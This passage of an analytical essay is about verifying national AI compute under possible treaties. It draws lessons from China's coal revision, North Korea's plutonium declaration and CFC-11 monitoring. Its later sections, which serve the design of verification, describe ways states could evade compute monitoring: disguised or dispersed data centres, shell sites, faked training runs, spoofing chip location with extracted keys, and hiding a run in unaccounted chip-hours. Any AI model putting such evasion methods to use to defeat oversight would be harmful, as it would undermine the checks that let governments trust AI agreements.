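Another part of it looks doubtful. Both articles describe a China Mobile computing centre in Hohhot with about 20,000 AI chips, more than 89 percent of them Chinese, but Xinhua gave its capacity as 6.7 EFLOPS and People's Daily gave it as more than 20. If both figures were right, the average chip's performance would have risen from 335 to 1,000 teraFLOP/s. The higher figure is unlikely to be a misprint, because a manager at the centre told People's Daily that one second of its work would take 8 billion people 80 years at one operation a second. That is about 2 × 10^19 operations, which matches 20 EFLOPS.

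It is more likely that someone changed how China Mobile's chips are rated than that the company replaced them with much faster ones, since the number of chips and the Chinese share stayed the same. A switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would explain a doubling but not a tripling. Photographs could help show whether the chips were replaced, because chips three times as fast would normally need more electricity and cooling. If the cooling equipment is the same as in June, the rating method probably changed. The difference of 13 EFLOPS is about 16 percent of the city's reported growth in AI capacity.

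### Converting OpenAI's gigawatts

Analysts don't need satellite images when a company reports its capacity in electrical power, as OpenAI did when it reported 0.2 gigawatts for the end of 2023 and 0.6 for the end of 2024. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI mostly kept its older chips, because it rents under long contracts, and that the chips it added each year resembled the mix Nvidia was selling at the time.

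A simpler version of the calculation gives a range of about 68,000 to 138,000 H100 equivalents. Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.45 kilowatts per chip after adding Epoch AI's 14 percent for networking and other equipment. If the 0.2 gigawatts ran only H100s, OpenAI had about 138,000 of them. The lower figure assumes it ran only A100s, which use less power but are about a third as fast.

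The 0.4 gigawatts added in 2024 would run about 275,000 H100s or H200s. That would bring the total at the end of the year to between 343,000 and 413,000 H100-equivalents, which fits Epoch AI's power-based estimate of 384,000. Epoch AI's estimate based on OpenAI's spending, 506,000, looks too high, because 0.6 gigawatts couldn't run that many H100s at their full rated power.

If OpenAI's gigawatts covered whole sites and cooling added 40 percent, the range would fall to between 245,000 and 295,000.

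The conversion from power to compute also changes every year as chips improve. OpenAI's power slightly more than tripled during 2025, to 1.9 gigawatts, while Epoch AI's estimate of its compute grew 4.5-fold. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, and the record for compute every seven months. A treaty that set limits in megawatts would therefore allow more computing each year.

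### Can electricity use bound a national total?

A country can't run more chips than its data centres can power, so their combined electricity supply limits its compute. For China, this limit is too high to be much use. Raymond's blog post for a market-research firm, *Top 5 Data Center Projects in China 2026*, puts the country's installed data-centre capacity at about 40 gigawatts in 2026, up from 32 at the end of 2025.

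That isn't a strong source, but the ministry's rack count implies a similar figure. China's standard rack is rated at 2.5 kilowatts, so the 13.73 million racks in use at the end of 2025 come to about 34 gigawatts. Raymond's figure may be converted from the rack count, in which case it is also a rating and nobody has measured the electricity used.

If all 40 gigawatts powered Ascend 910Cs, China would have about 20 million H100-equivalents, more than seven times the 2.6 million implied by the ministry's total for September 2026. The actual maximum is lower, since some of the power may go to cooling and much of the rest runs ordinary servers, but no published figure gives the AI share. With 910Cs, 2.6 million H100-equivalents would need only about 5 gigawatts, so the ministry could have doubled or halved its total and still stayed well within the national supply.

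Data centres use less electricity on average than their full capacity would draw. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that data centres worldwide used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, 45 percent of it in the United States and 25 percent in China. That is an average of about 21 gigawatts for the United States and 12 for China. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres draw 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, so dividing a country's average use by the maximum power of one chip would undercount its chips.

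The American ceiling should be more informative because AI accounts for more of the total. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's survey, most of them in the United States, have a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, which is large compared with the 21 gigawatts that all American data centres used on average in 2024. But the two totals are for different years, and the first measures capacity while the second measures use.

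Checking chip sales against estimated electricity use can also be circular. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory based its estimate that American data centres used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023 largely on equipment shipments and assumptions about how much power each machine uses. Using such an estimate to check a count of chip sales would partly mean comparing sales data with itself. Metered electricity would be a better test, although a figure based on utility sales could miss sites that generate their own power.

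### What do the surveys miss?

Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's operating AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The estimate divides the compute at known sites by a world total based on chip sales, so an error in either figure affects it.

Coverage of China appears much thinner. Four of the biggest sites that Epoch AI has found there (Horinger, Wuhu, Envision's site and another large campus in Ulanqab) together have about 305,000 H100-equivalents, 12 percent of the ministry's September total. Hohhot alone has 98 large data-centre projects, according to People's Daily, and many smaller sites attract no attention outside China.

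Ownership is also often unclear. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes the chips at the other Ulanqab campus as "possibly owned and used by ByteDance". It assumes the chips are Ascend 910Cs, which gives an estimate of 123,000 H100-equivalents. In Atlanta, Elon Musk's company xAI shares a building with other tenants, so the cooling equipment can't show how much of the compute is xAI's. The count of 11,000 H100s and about 1,448 A100s comes from a local filing instead, according to Globaia's published copy of Epoch AI's data.

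A photograph of spinning fans can't show how many chips are busy. Idle chips use less electricity, so hourly meter readings or thermal images would be more informative, but even a high reading wouldn't show whether the chips were training a model or answering users' questions.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* points out that the huge chillers at these sites are hard to hide. That is true of the usual designs, but Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside and can still house tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. A government that expected to be watched could choose a similar design or spread the chips out. Horinger's 170 megawatts, for example, would fit in 85 buildings of 2 megawatts each, which a satellite survey would be unlikely to distinguish from ordinary offices and factories.

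Overstating capacity would be easier still, because a state could build a convincing shell, with halls and cooling but no chips, for about a third of the cost of a working data centre. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which servers and networks account for $26 billion. Running the fans now and then would make the site look active.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one of several methods for monitoring future AI agreements. Its author contributed to Epoch AI's project and builds on that project's data, so the study isn't an independent test of the method. On-site inspections could cover much smaller sites. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026) orders energy inspections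 of computing facilities with more than 800 standard racks, a threshold of only about 2 megawatts. An inspector with access to a site's electricity bills and server rooms could check directly, within a day, what satellite analysts have to infer from images of the roof.

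## Why did China raise its past coal figures by up to 17 percent?

A national total also depends on small sites that no inspector visits. China's coal statistics are a well-documented case of a government missing such sites. In 2015 the National Bureau of Statistics raised its figures for the coal China had burned since 2000. It added about 600 million tonnes to the 2012 figure alone, more than 70 percent of the coal the United States burned in a year.

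*The Revision of China's Energy and Coal Consumption Data* (Mathews and Tan, 2015) reports that the bureau published the first new figures in its statistical abstract in May and fuller ones in its energy yearbook on 1 August, without drawing attention to either. The United States Energy Information Administration (EIA) wrote about them in September. Most of the world heard in November, just before the Paris climate summit, when the New York Times published *China Burns Much More Coal Than Reported, Complicating Climate Talks* (Buckley, 2015).

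The new figures came from China's third National Economic Census, which was meant to collect 2013 data on output and energy use from every organisation in industry and services. China's statistics bureau then used the 2013 data to correct its figures for 2000 to 2012. It had no new data for those years, so the revised figures are still estimates.

### Which percentage is right?

News reports and analysts gave several percentages for the same revision, and all of them can be correct.

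| Increase | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 17% | Weight of the coal burned in 2012, from 3.5 to 4.1 billion tonnes |
| Up to 14% | Energy in the coal burned in a single year |
| Up to 7% | Energy in the coal mined in a single year |
| 7% | Weight of all the coal burned from 2000 to 2012 |
| 11% | Energy in all the coal burned from 2000 to 2012 |

The second and third rows come from the EIA's *Recent statistical revisions suggest higher historical coal consumption in China* (2015). The research company BNEF calculated the last two, and the American environmental group NRDC reported them. These figures are lower than the single-year maximums because the bureau revised its figures for the first few years much less than those for later years.

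A tonne of coal contains less energy when it has more ash and water, so the revisions to weight and energy can differ. For 2012 and 2013, the revision raised weight by a larger percentage than energy, as would happen if the newly counted coal was of poor quality. Over the whole period, however, it raised energy by a larger percentage than weight. New coal alone could explain this only if each added tonne contained nearly 60 percent more energy than the average tonne already in the statistics, which is hard to believe of coal from small mines. Besides correcting the total, the bureau probably also changed a conversion factor by raising its estimate of the energy in a tonne of coal for the earlier years.

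The bureau raised its production figures by only half as much as its consumption figures because it already knew about some of the missing coal. Its 2012 records of mining, trade and stocks showed 274 million tonnes more coal available than its consumption figures accounted for, so it only had to add that coal to consumption. The other 330 million tonnes or so had been missing from both the supply and consumption figures.

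### How did the bureau miss so much coal?

Large companies report their energy use to the authorities throughout the year. According to Dialogue Earth's *China’s coal consumption and CO2 emissions*, these are companies with revenue above a few tens of millions of yuan, plus some key enterprises and state-owned companies. The bureau surveys samples of smaller firms less often and estimates the missing data by extrapolating from the large ones. These estimates can be very inaccurate because a village brickworks may use fuel very differently from a modern steel plant.

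David Fridley of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory told NRDC that until 2009 the authorities only estimated energy use below the county level. Many coal users at that level, and even some in cities, never entered the official reporting system, Renmin University environmental economist Song Guojun said in *China raises coal use figures by billions of tonnes* (2015), a report by the news agency AFP.

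The same census led the bureau to raise its estimate of China's 2013 GDP by 3.4 percent and its estimate of energy from coal by 13.6 percent. If both corrections came from the same missing firms, those firms used about four times as much coal per yuan of output as the economy as a whole. This comparison is rough because the bureau may have been better at estimating missing output than missing fuel.

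BNEF concluded that the vast majority of the uncounted coal came from small illegal mines, which the government had been trying to close. Their owners had a reason not to report output, since doing so would have revealed that the mines were still open. In the late 1990s, the government had also ordered small mines to shut, and many kept operating but stopped reporting their output. For a time, Buckley writes, China seemed to have achieved economic growth without higher emissions.

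Most of the uncounted coal went to industry. Mathews and Tan attribute almost a quarter of the 2012 revision to coal mining and washing, 14 percent to chemicals, 13 percent to cement and other mineral products, and 11 percent to power generation. BNEF calculates that the revision lowered the power sector's reported coal use by 6.3 percent over the whole period. They disagree about whether the power sector's figure rose or fell, but neither attributes much of the missing coal to power stations, which are large, few and easy to survey.

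### What were the warning signs?

China's own statistics had contained signs of an undercount for years. The bureau's coal accounts include an entry for "statistical error", the difference between the coal available and recorded consumption. Fridley noted that this error grew from 55 million tonnes in 2009 to 274 million in 2012. *Uncertainties around reductions in China's coal use and CO2 emissions* reports that it was by then larger than the total coal consumption of any other country except the United States and India. After the revision, the error for 2013 was 6 million tonnes.

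A second sign was that the provinces' coal figures in 2012 added up to 24 percent more than the national total, a gap of about 800 million tonnes. That same year, Guan and co-authors described a "gigatonne gap" in China's carbon dioxide inventories. The provinces' reported coal imports from one another also differed from their reported exports to one another by a few hundred million tonnes. The two totals would match if every province's records were right.

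The official explanation for the gap between the national total and the higher provincial sum was double-counting by companies that operate in several provinces. But the revision raised the national total for 2012 enough to close about three-quarters of the gap. If the revised total is right, double-counting and other provincial errors can explain only the remaining quarter.

Some gap between the national and provincial figures is normal because they are calculated differently. The National Bureau of Statistics of China (2023) said that it calculates national energy use mainly from supply data, while provinces calculate theirs mainly from consumption data. The national total is therefore not the sum of the provincial totals. The difference in methods doesn't explain why the gap kept widening before 2013.

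Satellite observations also tend to agree better with the provincial energy data than with the national data. Zhou Fengqi, an adviser to NRDC, told AFP that experts had always noticed a gap between the coal industry association's figures and the bureau's.

In 2014 an analyst could have concluded from these signs that the 2012 total was probably too low by at least 274 million tonnes, and perhaps by as much as 800 million. The bureau's correction of 600 million falls within that range.

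*New dynamics of energy use and CO2 emissions in China* (2018) recommends calculating consumption from production and trade, and finds that the result is within 3 percent of the revised official series. The close match is limited evidence that the method is reliable, because the bureau had also revised its production figures. Before 2015, the same calculation would have missed the coal from unreported mines.

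### How much carbon did the revision add?

Researchers normally estimate the carbon dioxide from coal by multiplying

CO2 = energy in the coal × carbon per unit of energy × share of the carbon that burns × 44/12

The bureau added about 336 million tonnes of coal-equivalent, a unit of energy equal to 29.3 gigajoules per tonne, to its coal figure for 2013. Korsbakken and colleagues, of the climate research centre CICERO in Oslo, used 26.32 tonnes of carbon per terajoule and assumed that 92 percent of it burns. Converting the weight of that carbon to the weight of carbon dioxide gives about 870 million tonnes. Their full estimate is 925 million tonnes because the bureau also made small upward revisions to oil and gas.

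The revision raised China's estimated fossil-fuel emissions by 11 percent for 2013 and by 9 percent, or 7.6 billion tonnes, for 2000 to 2013. When Korsbakken and colleagues tried much wider ranges for the coal's carbon content and the share of it that burns, the 2013 increase stayed between 895 million and 1 billion tonnes, so the main uncertainty was the amount of coal.

The International Energy Agency expected to raise its estimates for 2011 and 2012 by only 4 to 6 percent. Those estimates may already have included some of the coal that China had recorded as supplied but not as used. How much an official revision changes an outside estimate depends on which official series the estimate was based on.

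In August 2015, however, Liu and co-authors reported in Nature that other estimates had overstated Chinese emissions by up to 14 percent, largely because a tonne of Chinese coal contains less carbon than researchers had assumed. Offsetting this 14 percent against the 11 percent increase would count part of the missing coal twice, because Liu and co-authors had already replaced the bureau's consumption figures with the higher ones based on supply.

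Critics disputed the value that Liu and colleagues used for the carbon in a tonne of coal. But their value for the carbon per unit of energy was within 0.1 percent of the one in an official Chinese inventory, and the share of carbon they assumed burns was also close, at 92 percent compared with the inventory's 94.3 percent. Korsbakken and colleagues could therefore use Liu's factors per unit of energy without taking a side in that dispute.

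The choice of emission factors can matter as much as the coal revision did. *China CO2 emission accounts 1997–2015* calculates emissions with eight sets of factors. Results from Liu's set and several official ones fall within the study's margin of error, but those from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's default factors are 10 percent above its upper limit.

Growth rates were more reliable than levels. Korsbakken and colleagues found that the bureau's revisions after the censuses changed yearly growth in coal energy by an average of only 0.38 percentage points, and that 11 of the 32 changes were downward. An undercount that stays at about the same percentage every year has little effect on growth rates.

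Even a small change mattered because growth was close to zero. The bureau first reported that coal use fell 2.9 percent by weight in 2014, and the International Energy Agency concluded that China's emissions had fallen. Later data showed almost no change in the energy from coal, and Korsbakken and colleagues estimated that emissions had risen by 0.8 percent.

### Was the government hiding the coal?

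Mathews and Tan think poor data collection explains the revision better than deliberate underreporting, which much of the foreign coverage implied. They think so mainly because China's statistics bureau had undercounted clean energy as well. It raised its figures for non-fossil energy by 15 to 22 percent, more than it raised those for coal. A government trying to improve its climate record would be unlikely to have understated its hydropower.

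This argument is weaker than it looks because the increase in clean energy may reflect a change of definition. Large dams, nuclear plants and wind farms sell metered electricity, so surveys seem unlikely to have missed that much of it. Some of the increase may have come from small hydropower stations, but the bureau may also have changed how it converts electricity into coal-equivalent. An increase caused by that change would not be evidence about anyone's honesty over coal.

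China's climate pledges are better evidence, because hiding the coal would have done little to help the government meet them. It had promised that emissions would peak by about 2030 but hadn't said at what level. It had also promised to cut carbon intensity, or emissions per unit of GDP, from its 2005 level. The bureau raised its figures for energy from coal by 12 to 14 percent for every year from 2005 on, so the percentage cut since 2005 hardly changed.

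Publishing the revision was awkward for the government, which had set a limit of 4.2 billion tonnes of coal a year by 2020. The new figure for 2013 was already 4.24 billion. Officials who wanted to protect the government's reputation would not have released that number in the months before a climate summit.

The bureau has revised coal almost exclusively upward. Either manipulation or honest error could produce this pattern, because surveys that miss small firms always give totals that are too low. It is fairer to criticise the bureau for never explaining the size of the revision or publishing the calculation. As Dialogue Earth acknowledges, outsiders can't be certain whether the inconsistencies shrank because the data improved or because statisticians adjusted their methods until the numbers matched.

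There is little evidence that provincial leaders inflated their coal figures, although a popular theory is that they exaggerated industrial output and coal use to make their economies look stronger. The revised national total moved towards the provinces' figures, which suggests that the provinces' figures were more accurate. The theory was still reasonable, because local officials did misreport air pollution when their superiors rewarded them for clean air.

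The old coal total was too low, but the bureau probably didn't falsify it. Analysts have identified deliberate concealment mostly by mine owners, and perhaps by the owners of steel mills built without permits, who were hiding their businesses from the government.

### What has China revised since?

China has held five economic censuses, and the National Bureau of Statistics of China revised GDP after each. The table's GDP figures are for the census year and come from Yicai Global's *China revises preliminary calculation of 2018 GDP*, the bureau's *Bulletin on the Revision of GDP Data in 2018* (2019) and a later bureau bulletin (2024). The coal column, from Korsbakken and colleagues, shows typical increases in energy from coal for the years after 2000.

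| Census year | Increase in GDP | Increase in coal energy |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 16.8% | – |
| 2008 | 4.4% | 5–10% |
| 2013 | 3.4% | 10–15% |
| 2018 | 2.1% | – |
| 2023 | 2.7% | – |

The third census led to a larger coal revision than the second but a smaller GDP revision, so a small correction to GDP does not mean the energy figures are sound. Provincial energy data changed again after the fourth census, as when the Fujian Bureau of Statistics adjusted its figures for 2013 to 2017. The fifth census also covered energy production and use.

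Another error as large as the one in 2015 is less likely. Fridley did not expect one, and noted that the 2013 census was the second to collect energy data below the county level. *An emissions-socioeconomic inventory of Chinese cities* puts the gap between national and provincial fossil fuel figures at 5 percent after the revisions.

More recent disputes are about definitions, including that of energy intensity, the energy used per unit of GDP. In a 2026 article, the National Bureau of Statistics of China reported that energy intensity had fallen 16.1 percent from 2021 to 2025, beating the target of 13.5 percent. That figure excludes fossil fuels used as raw materials and all non-fossil energy. Agora Energy China's *China's energy transition and climate status report 2026* (2026) lists a fall of only 4.4 percent for the same five years, apparently under the old definition.

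The carbon-intensity figure changed too, as Myllyvirta (2026), in *China’s new carbon metric leaves Germany-sized gap in its emissions*, worked out. The government's yearly reports for 2021 to 2025 added up to a fall of 12.4 percent, well short of the 18 percent target. In March 2026 its new five-year plan gave the fall as 17.7 percent. GDP grew by about 30 percent over the period, so the two figures imply different growth in emissions:

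old figure: (1 − 0.124) × 1.30 ≈ 1.14, or growth of 14%

new figure: (1 − 0.177) × 1.30 ≈ 1.07, or growth of 7%

A footnote in an official report suggests that the new measure includes emissions from industrial processes such as cement-making, which have fallen, and excludes fossil fuels used as raw materials for chemicals, which have grown quickly. Myllyvirta recalculated emissions on that basis and could explain only about half of the difference, leaving around 380 million tonnes a year unexplained. Agora Energy China estimates that intensity fell by 14.3 percent, which is between the two official figures, and notes that the government has published no detailed reconciliation.

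This case is more suspicious than the coal revision. The bureau's new coal figures put China over one of its own limits, while the new carbon measure made it appear that China had only narrowly missed a target it had clearly missed under the old one. The government may have good reasons for the new definition, but it should have used it to recalculate the target too.

### Could China's computing total be wrong in the same way?

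China had 4.236 million industrial companies at the end of 2023, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué on the Fifth National Economic Census (No. 3)* (2024), and any of them might burn coal. If 100,000 small factories each burned 6,000 unreported tonnes a year, they would account for the full 600 million tonnes.

AI chips are far more concentrated. The computing equivalents of those factories would be universities, hospitals, trading firms and local computing centres with a few servers each. An undercount of 17 percent in the industry ministry's total for September 2026 would be about 450,000 H100-equivalents. To miss that many in small centres with 100 H100-equivalents each, the ministry would have to overlook about 4,500 centres. Many small companies rent their computing from a cloud provider, whose data centres are much easier to count. A large undercount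 would more likely come from a few big owners, since missing 45 clusters of 10,000 chips would be enough.

Concentrated ownership doesn't guarantee a complete count, though. Estimates from chip sales suggest that in June 2025 the ministry was missing at least a third of the AI chips in China, a larger share than the bureau ever missed when counting coal. But because there are so few large owners, the ministry could correct most of an error like this by contacting a few dozen companies, whereas correcting the coal figures took a national census.

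Like the operators of the illegal mines, owners of smuggled chips have reasons to avoid attention. But the mine operators were breaking Chinese law and hiding from Beijing, while chip smuggling mainly breaks American law. The chip owners therefore have less to fear from a Chinese ministry, provided it publishes only totals.

Supply records should be more reliable for chips than they were for coal. Thousands of people could dig coal without a permit, which kept the bureau's production figures too low for years. Nobody can make advanced AI chips in an unlicensed workshop, so the main gap in the supply records is smuggling.

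Chips also last for years, so an inspector who arrives in 2028 can still count most of the chips installed in 2026 and look up when their owners bought them. The bureau could not weigh coal that had been burned in 2005, so it had to extrapolate from 2013. The disadvantage of this durability is that a chip missing from one year's total will be missing from every later total until someone finds it or its owner scraps it.

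The choice of unit matters much more for computing than for coal. Measuring coal by energy instead of weight changed the size of the revision by a few percentage points, while changing the number format can multiply a computing total many times. As a result, growth rates may be the least reliable part of China's computing statistics, as the eightfold jump in early 2025 showed, even though they were the more reliable part of its coal statistics.

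For coal, the provinces' higher sum turned out to be closer to the truth. But if Chinese cities reported more computing power than the ministry does, their higher figures could just as easily be the wrong ones, because mayors gain from reporting large computing centres and some cities include centres that are still under construction.

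## What have treaties done when national figures proved wrong?

No treaty duty depended on China's coal total, so the statistics bureau could correct it without anyone else's approval. Nuclear, ozone and climate treaties base duties on figures that states report about themselves, and some of those figures have turned out to be wrong. Researchers have drawn on this experience to design ways to verify AI compute, though most of their designs have not been implemented.

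### North Korea's 100 grams of plutonium

In May 1992 North Korea gave a list of its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries without nuclear weapons aren't secretly making them. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) puts the plutonium on the list at about 100 grams, too little for even a crude bomb. North Korean officials said they had separated it from a few damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990.

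Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped the insides of the sealed boxes where technicians had handled the finished product. One isotope in the wipes worked as a clock. Plutonium-241 slowly decays into americium-241, with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the clock restarts at zero each time:

years since separation ≈ 20.6 × ln(1 + americium-241 ÷ remaining plutonium-241)

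A ratio of 5 percent corresponds to about one year, 10 percent to two years and 16 percent to three. The samples indicated separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

The plutonium-240 measurements revealed a second contradiction. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of its plutonium that becomes plutonium-240, so plutonium and waste from the same rods should have the same share. The declared plutonium and waste had different shares, and Hans Blix, the agency's director general, compared them to "two gloves which don't match" in a briefing to the UN Security Council published by the IAEA (1993). The mismatch meant there had to be more plutonium and more waste than had been declared.

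North Korea replied that waste from a small experiment in 1975 had got mixed in, and that the IAEA had misjudged how unevenly a reactor irradiates its fuel. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought this could explain a few of the inconsistencies, but not the measurements from the sealed boxes.

The isotopes could not show how much plutonium was missing. The extra material was a few tens of grams at most if it came from a small research reactor, but could be several kilograms if it came from the larger reactor at Yongbyon. Albright gives a range of 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two weapons, but warns that such estimates may be high because nobody wanted to be caught underestimating.

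The agency therefore looked for the waste. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix said that producing each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. At that rate, the declared 100 grams would have left about 20 cubic metres, and 6 to 13 kilograms would have left 1,200 to 2,600 cubic metres.

Satellite photographs showed two likely places for it. One was a building near the separation plant. Inspectors had visited it in September 1992 and thought it had only one storey, but older photographs showed a lower storey that someone had since buried. The other was an outdoor site that workers had covered with earth and planted with trees.

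In February 1993 the agency formally requested a "special inspection" of both sites. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military and the agency was using intelligence from a third party. On 1 April the agency's board found North Korea in breach of its agreement. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) bases the finding on North Korea's refusal to give access and information, not on hidden plutonium, which nobody had proved. The agreement sensibly treated refusal as a breach, so the agency could establish a violation without knowing the true figure.

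Detection worked much better than punishment, as it had with Greece's deficits. North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal. In 1994 it unloaded the Yongbyon reactor so fast that inspectors couldn't choose rods from known positions to check whether the original fuel was still there. The International Atomic Energy Agency cut off about $250,000 a year in technical aid. The United States sought UN sanctions but met opposition from China and Japan, and settled for a freeze on further work. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

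The rules did change for other countries. Iraq had also run a secret weapons programme, part of it near sites that inspectors were visiting, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995). An oral history from PNNL, an American national laboratory, names Iraq, South Africa and North Korea as the cases that led to the Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit undeclared places to resolve doubts, and can demand access to a building within 24 hours, or within two hours if they are already on the site. The protocol is voluntary, and North Korea never accepted it.

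Computing leaves less physical evidence than producing plutonium does. Its main by-product is heat, which an inspector can't sample a year later. A model's weights may show which type of chip was used, but not how many hours the chip ran.

### A banned gas in the air

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam, and it destroys the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol has banned production of such gases for uses that release them into the air since 2010, according to *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product*. States report their own production, but scientists can check the world total by measuring the air:

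emissions = yearly change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed in the upper atmosphere

If the amount of the gas in the air falls more slowly than natural destruction alone would cause, someone is still releasing it. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the American agency NOAA and colleagues reported in Nature that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 percent, after 2012, although reported production was close to zero.

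Old foam and refrigerators leak CFC-11 for decades, so some emissions were expected. *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions* modelled these leaks and found that they could roughly explain the measurements for 2010 to 2012, but not the later increase, which the model could reproduce only by including unreported production.

Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues then looked for the source using stations in South Korea and Japan. In 2019 they traced about 7,000 tonnes a year of the increase to eastern China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. That was at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. They couldn't locate the rest, because much of the world is too far from a suitable station.

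By then the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had reported that 18 Chinese companies admitted using CFC-11 in foam. The treaty's members asked their technical panel for a report on the emissions (TEAP, 2019). Chinese authorities inspected more than a thousand companies, punished some that had used the gas and closed illegal production sites. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes a year between 2018 and 2019, roughly to their level before the rise, and eastern China accounted for a large part of the fall.

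The CFC-11 case went far better than the North Korean one, probably mainly because the Chinese government wasn't defending the unreported production. The producers were hiding it from Beijing, like the owners of illegal coal mines, so enforcing the treaty also meant enforcing Chinese law. Measurements were still needed afterwards. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* (Western, Redington and colleagues, 2022) reported another increase, this time in a gas that had replaced CFC-11 in many foams.

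AI has nothing like the atmosphere, where every producer's emissions mix and anyone can take a sample. Worldwide chip sales figures come closest, but they depend on the sellers' records.

### What did Kyoto do with a deficient inventory?

The Kyoto Protocol limited the greenhouse-gas emissions of industrialised countries, which calculated those emissions themselves. Expert teams reviewed the calculations. If a country left out part of its emissions inventory or didn't follow the agreed methods, it first had a chance to correct the problem. If it didn't, the reviewers substituted their own figure, deliberately erring against the country. The UNFCCC, the UN climate convention, lists this rule as decision 20/CMP.1.

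Reviewers started with a basic estimate, for example from international default values or the country's own trend. Under the UNFCCC's *Technical guidance on methodologies for adjustments under Article 5, paragraph 2*, they then multiplied it by a "conservativeness factor" that grew with the uncertainty.

| Uncertainty of the estimate | Factor for current emissions |
|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 1.02 |
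| 10–30% | 1.06 |
| 30–50% | 1.12 |
| 50–100% | 1.21 |
| Over 100% | 1.37 |

If a country left out a source estimated at 10 million tonnes, with an uncertainty of 40 percent, reviewers would multiply the estimate by 1.12 and add 11.2 million tonnes. Such factors are fairly mild, because the true value still has about a one-in-four chance of exceeding the adjusted figure if errors follow a log-normal distribution, a bell curve stretched towards high values.

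Reviewers multiplied base-year estimates by factors below 1, because a country with higher base-year emissions was allowed to emit more later. The UNFCCC applied the same approach to forests and land use. A cautious estimate could therefore be high or low, depending on which error would benefit the country.

Under the rule, a country could also lose the right to trade emission permits if the adjustments raised its total by more than 7 percent in a single year. But reviewers could only adjust for gaps they had noticed. China had no emissions limit under Kyoto, but even if it had, reviewers would have needed to know about the illegal mines to adjust for them.

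### When may a country change an old figure?

Under the Montreal Protocol, a country must cut its use of a substance by set percentages from a baseline, usually its use in particular past years. Raising the baseline lets the country use more later, so the treaty's members require evidence for a change. To request one under UNEP's *Decision XV/19*, a country identifies the wrong figure, proposes a new one and explains how it collected and checked both. It can support the request with invoices, surveys and customs records, including those of its trading partners. The decision allows for the possibility that original documents may no longer exist, and a country can invite a representative of the treaty's compliance committee to examine the evidence on site.

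Turkmenistan asked to raise its 1998 figure for methyl bromide, a pesticide, from zero to 14.3 tonnes, weighted by damage to the ozone layer. A baseline of zero would have allowed it no methyl bromide. Turkmenistan had inspected the places that used the pesticide, and the members accepted its evidence, according to UNEP's *Decision XIX/24*. Libya and Mozambique also succeeded, according to UNEP's *Decision XXVI/14*, which explains that the implementation committee examines each request before all the members vote. In 2025, Armenia asked to revise its hydrofluorocarbon figures for 2020 to 2022, but the committee found its evidence insufficient, according to UNEP's *list of implementation committee recommendations*.

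A treaty on AI would need both Kyoto's rule, which supplies a number when a state reports none or a bad one, and Montreal's, which would be more useful when a definition changes. If Montreal's rule had covered China's computing total, the ministry would have had to explain the new number format and recalculate the old figure when it raised its total eightfold in three months.

### What would states declare about AI?

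Existing laws require developers to report to their own governments, but a treaty would need rival governments to believe the reports. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. In confidential declarations, owners would list their large clusters of chips, and users would list what they ran on them, including the training code, the data and the resulting models.

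| Declared item | Main checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number, type and place of chips | Inspectors count them, install cameras and follow random samples from factory to scrapping | Millions of existing chips have no such record |
| Data centres | Visits during construction, satellite images, suppliers' records, whistleblowers | Small or disguised sites |
| Training runs | Inspectors rerun random parts and compare the results | A developer might design a fake run to pass |
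| Total use of the chips | Power meters and other sensors | Measurement error can hide a run |

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think physical inspections of chips could start immediately. They also describe checking a chip's location by having it answer signals from servers in known places. The response time limits how far the chip can be from each server. But each chip signs its answers with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be elsewhere.

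To check a training run, inspectors would repeat parts of it from saved copies of the model. If 10 percent of the run were fake and inspectors recognised every fake part they repeated, repeating 30 randomly chosen parts would expose the fakery 96 percent of the time. If only 1 percent were fake, the same check would expose it 26 percent of the time. Honest reruns can also differ slightly from the original, because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently, so the test must allow small differences without letting a cheat exploit them.

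A developer could declare one run honestly and hide another. Inspectors would therefore compare the work that the chips did with the work that the developer declared:

unexplained chip-hours = measured chip-hours − chip-hours needed for the declared work

How much computing inspectors can account for depends on how efficiently the declared work could have run, which is hard to estimate for someone else's software. Suppose they can account for 95 percent of a fleet of 100,000 chips. The remaining 5 percent comes to 120,000 chip-hours a day, enough to complete DeepSeek-V3's final training run of 2.788 million chip-hours in about 23 days. A more precise check might need a sensor on every chip, which Baker and colleagues say could mean making and installing millions of them.

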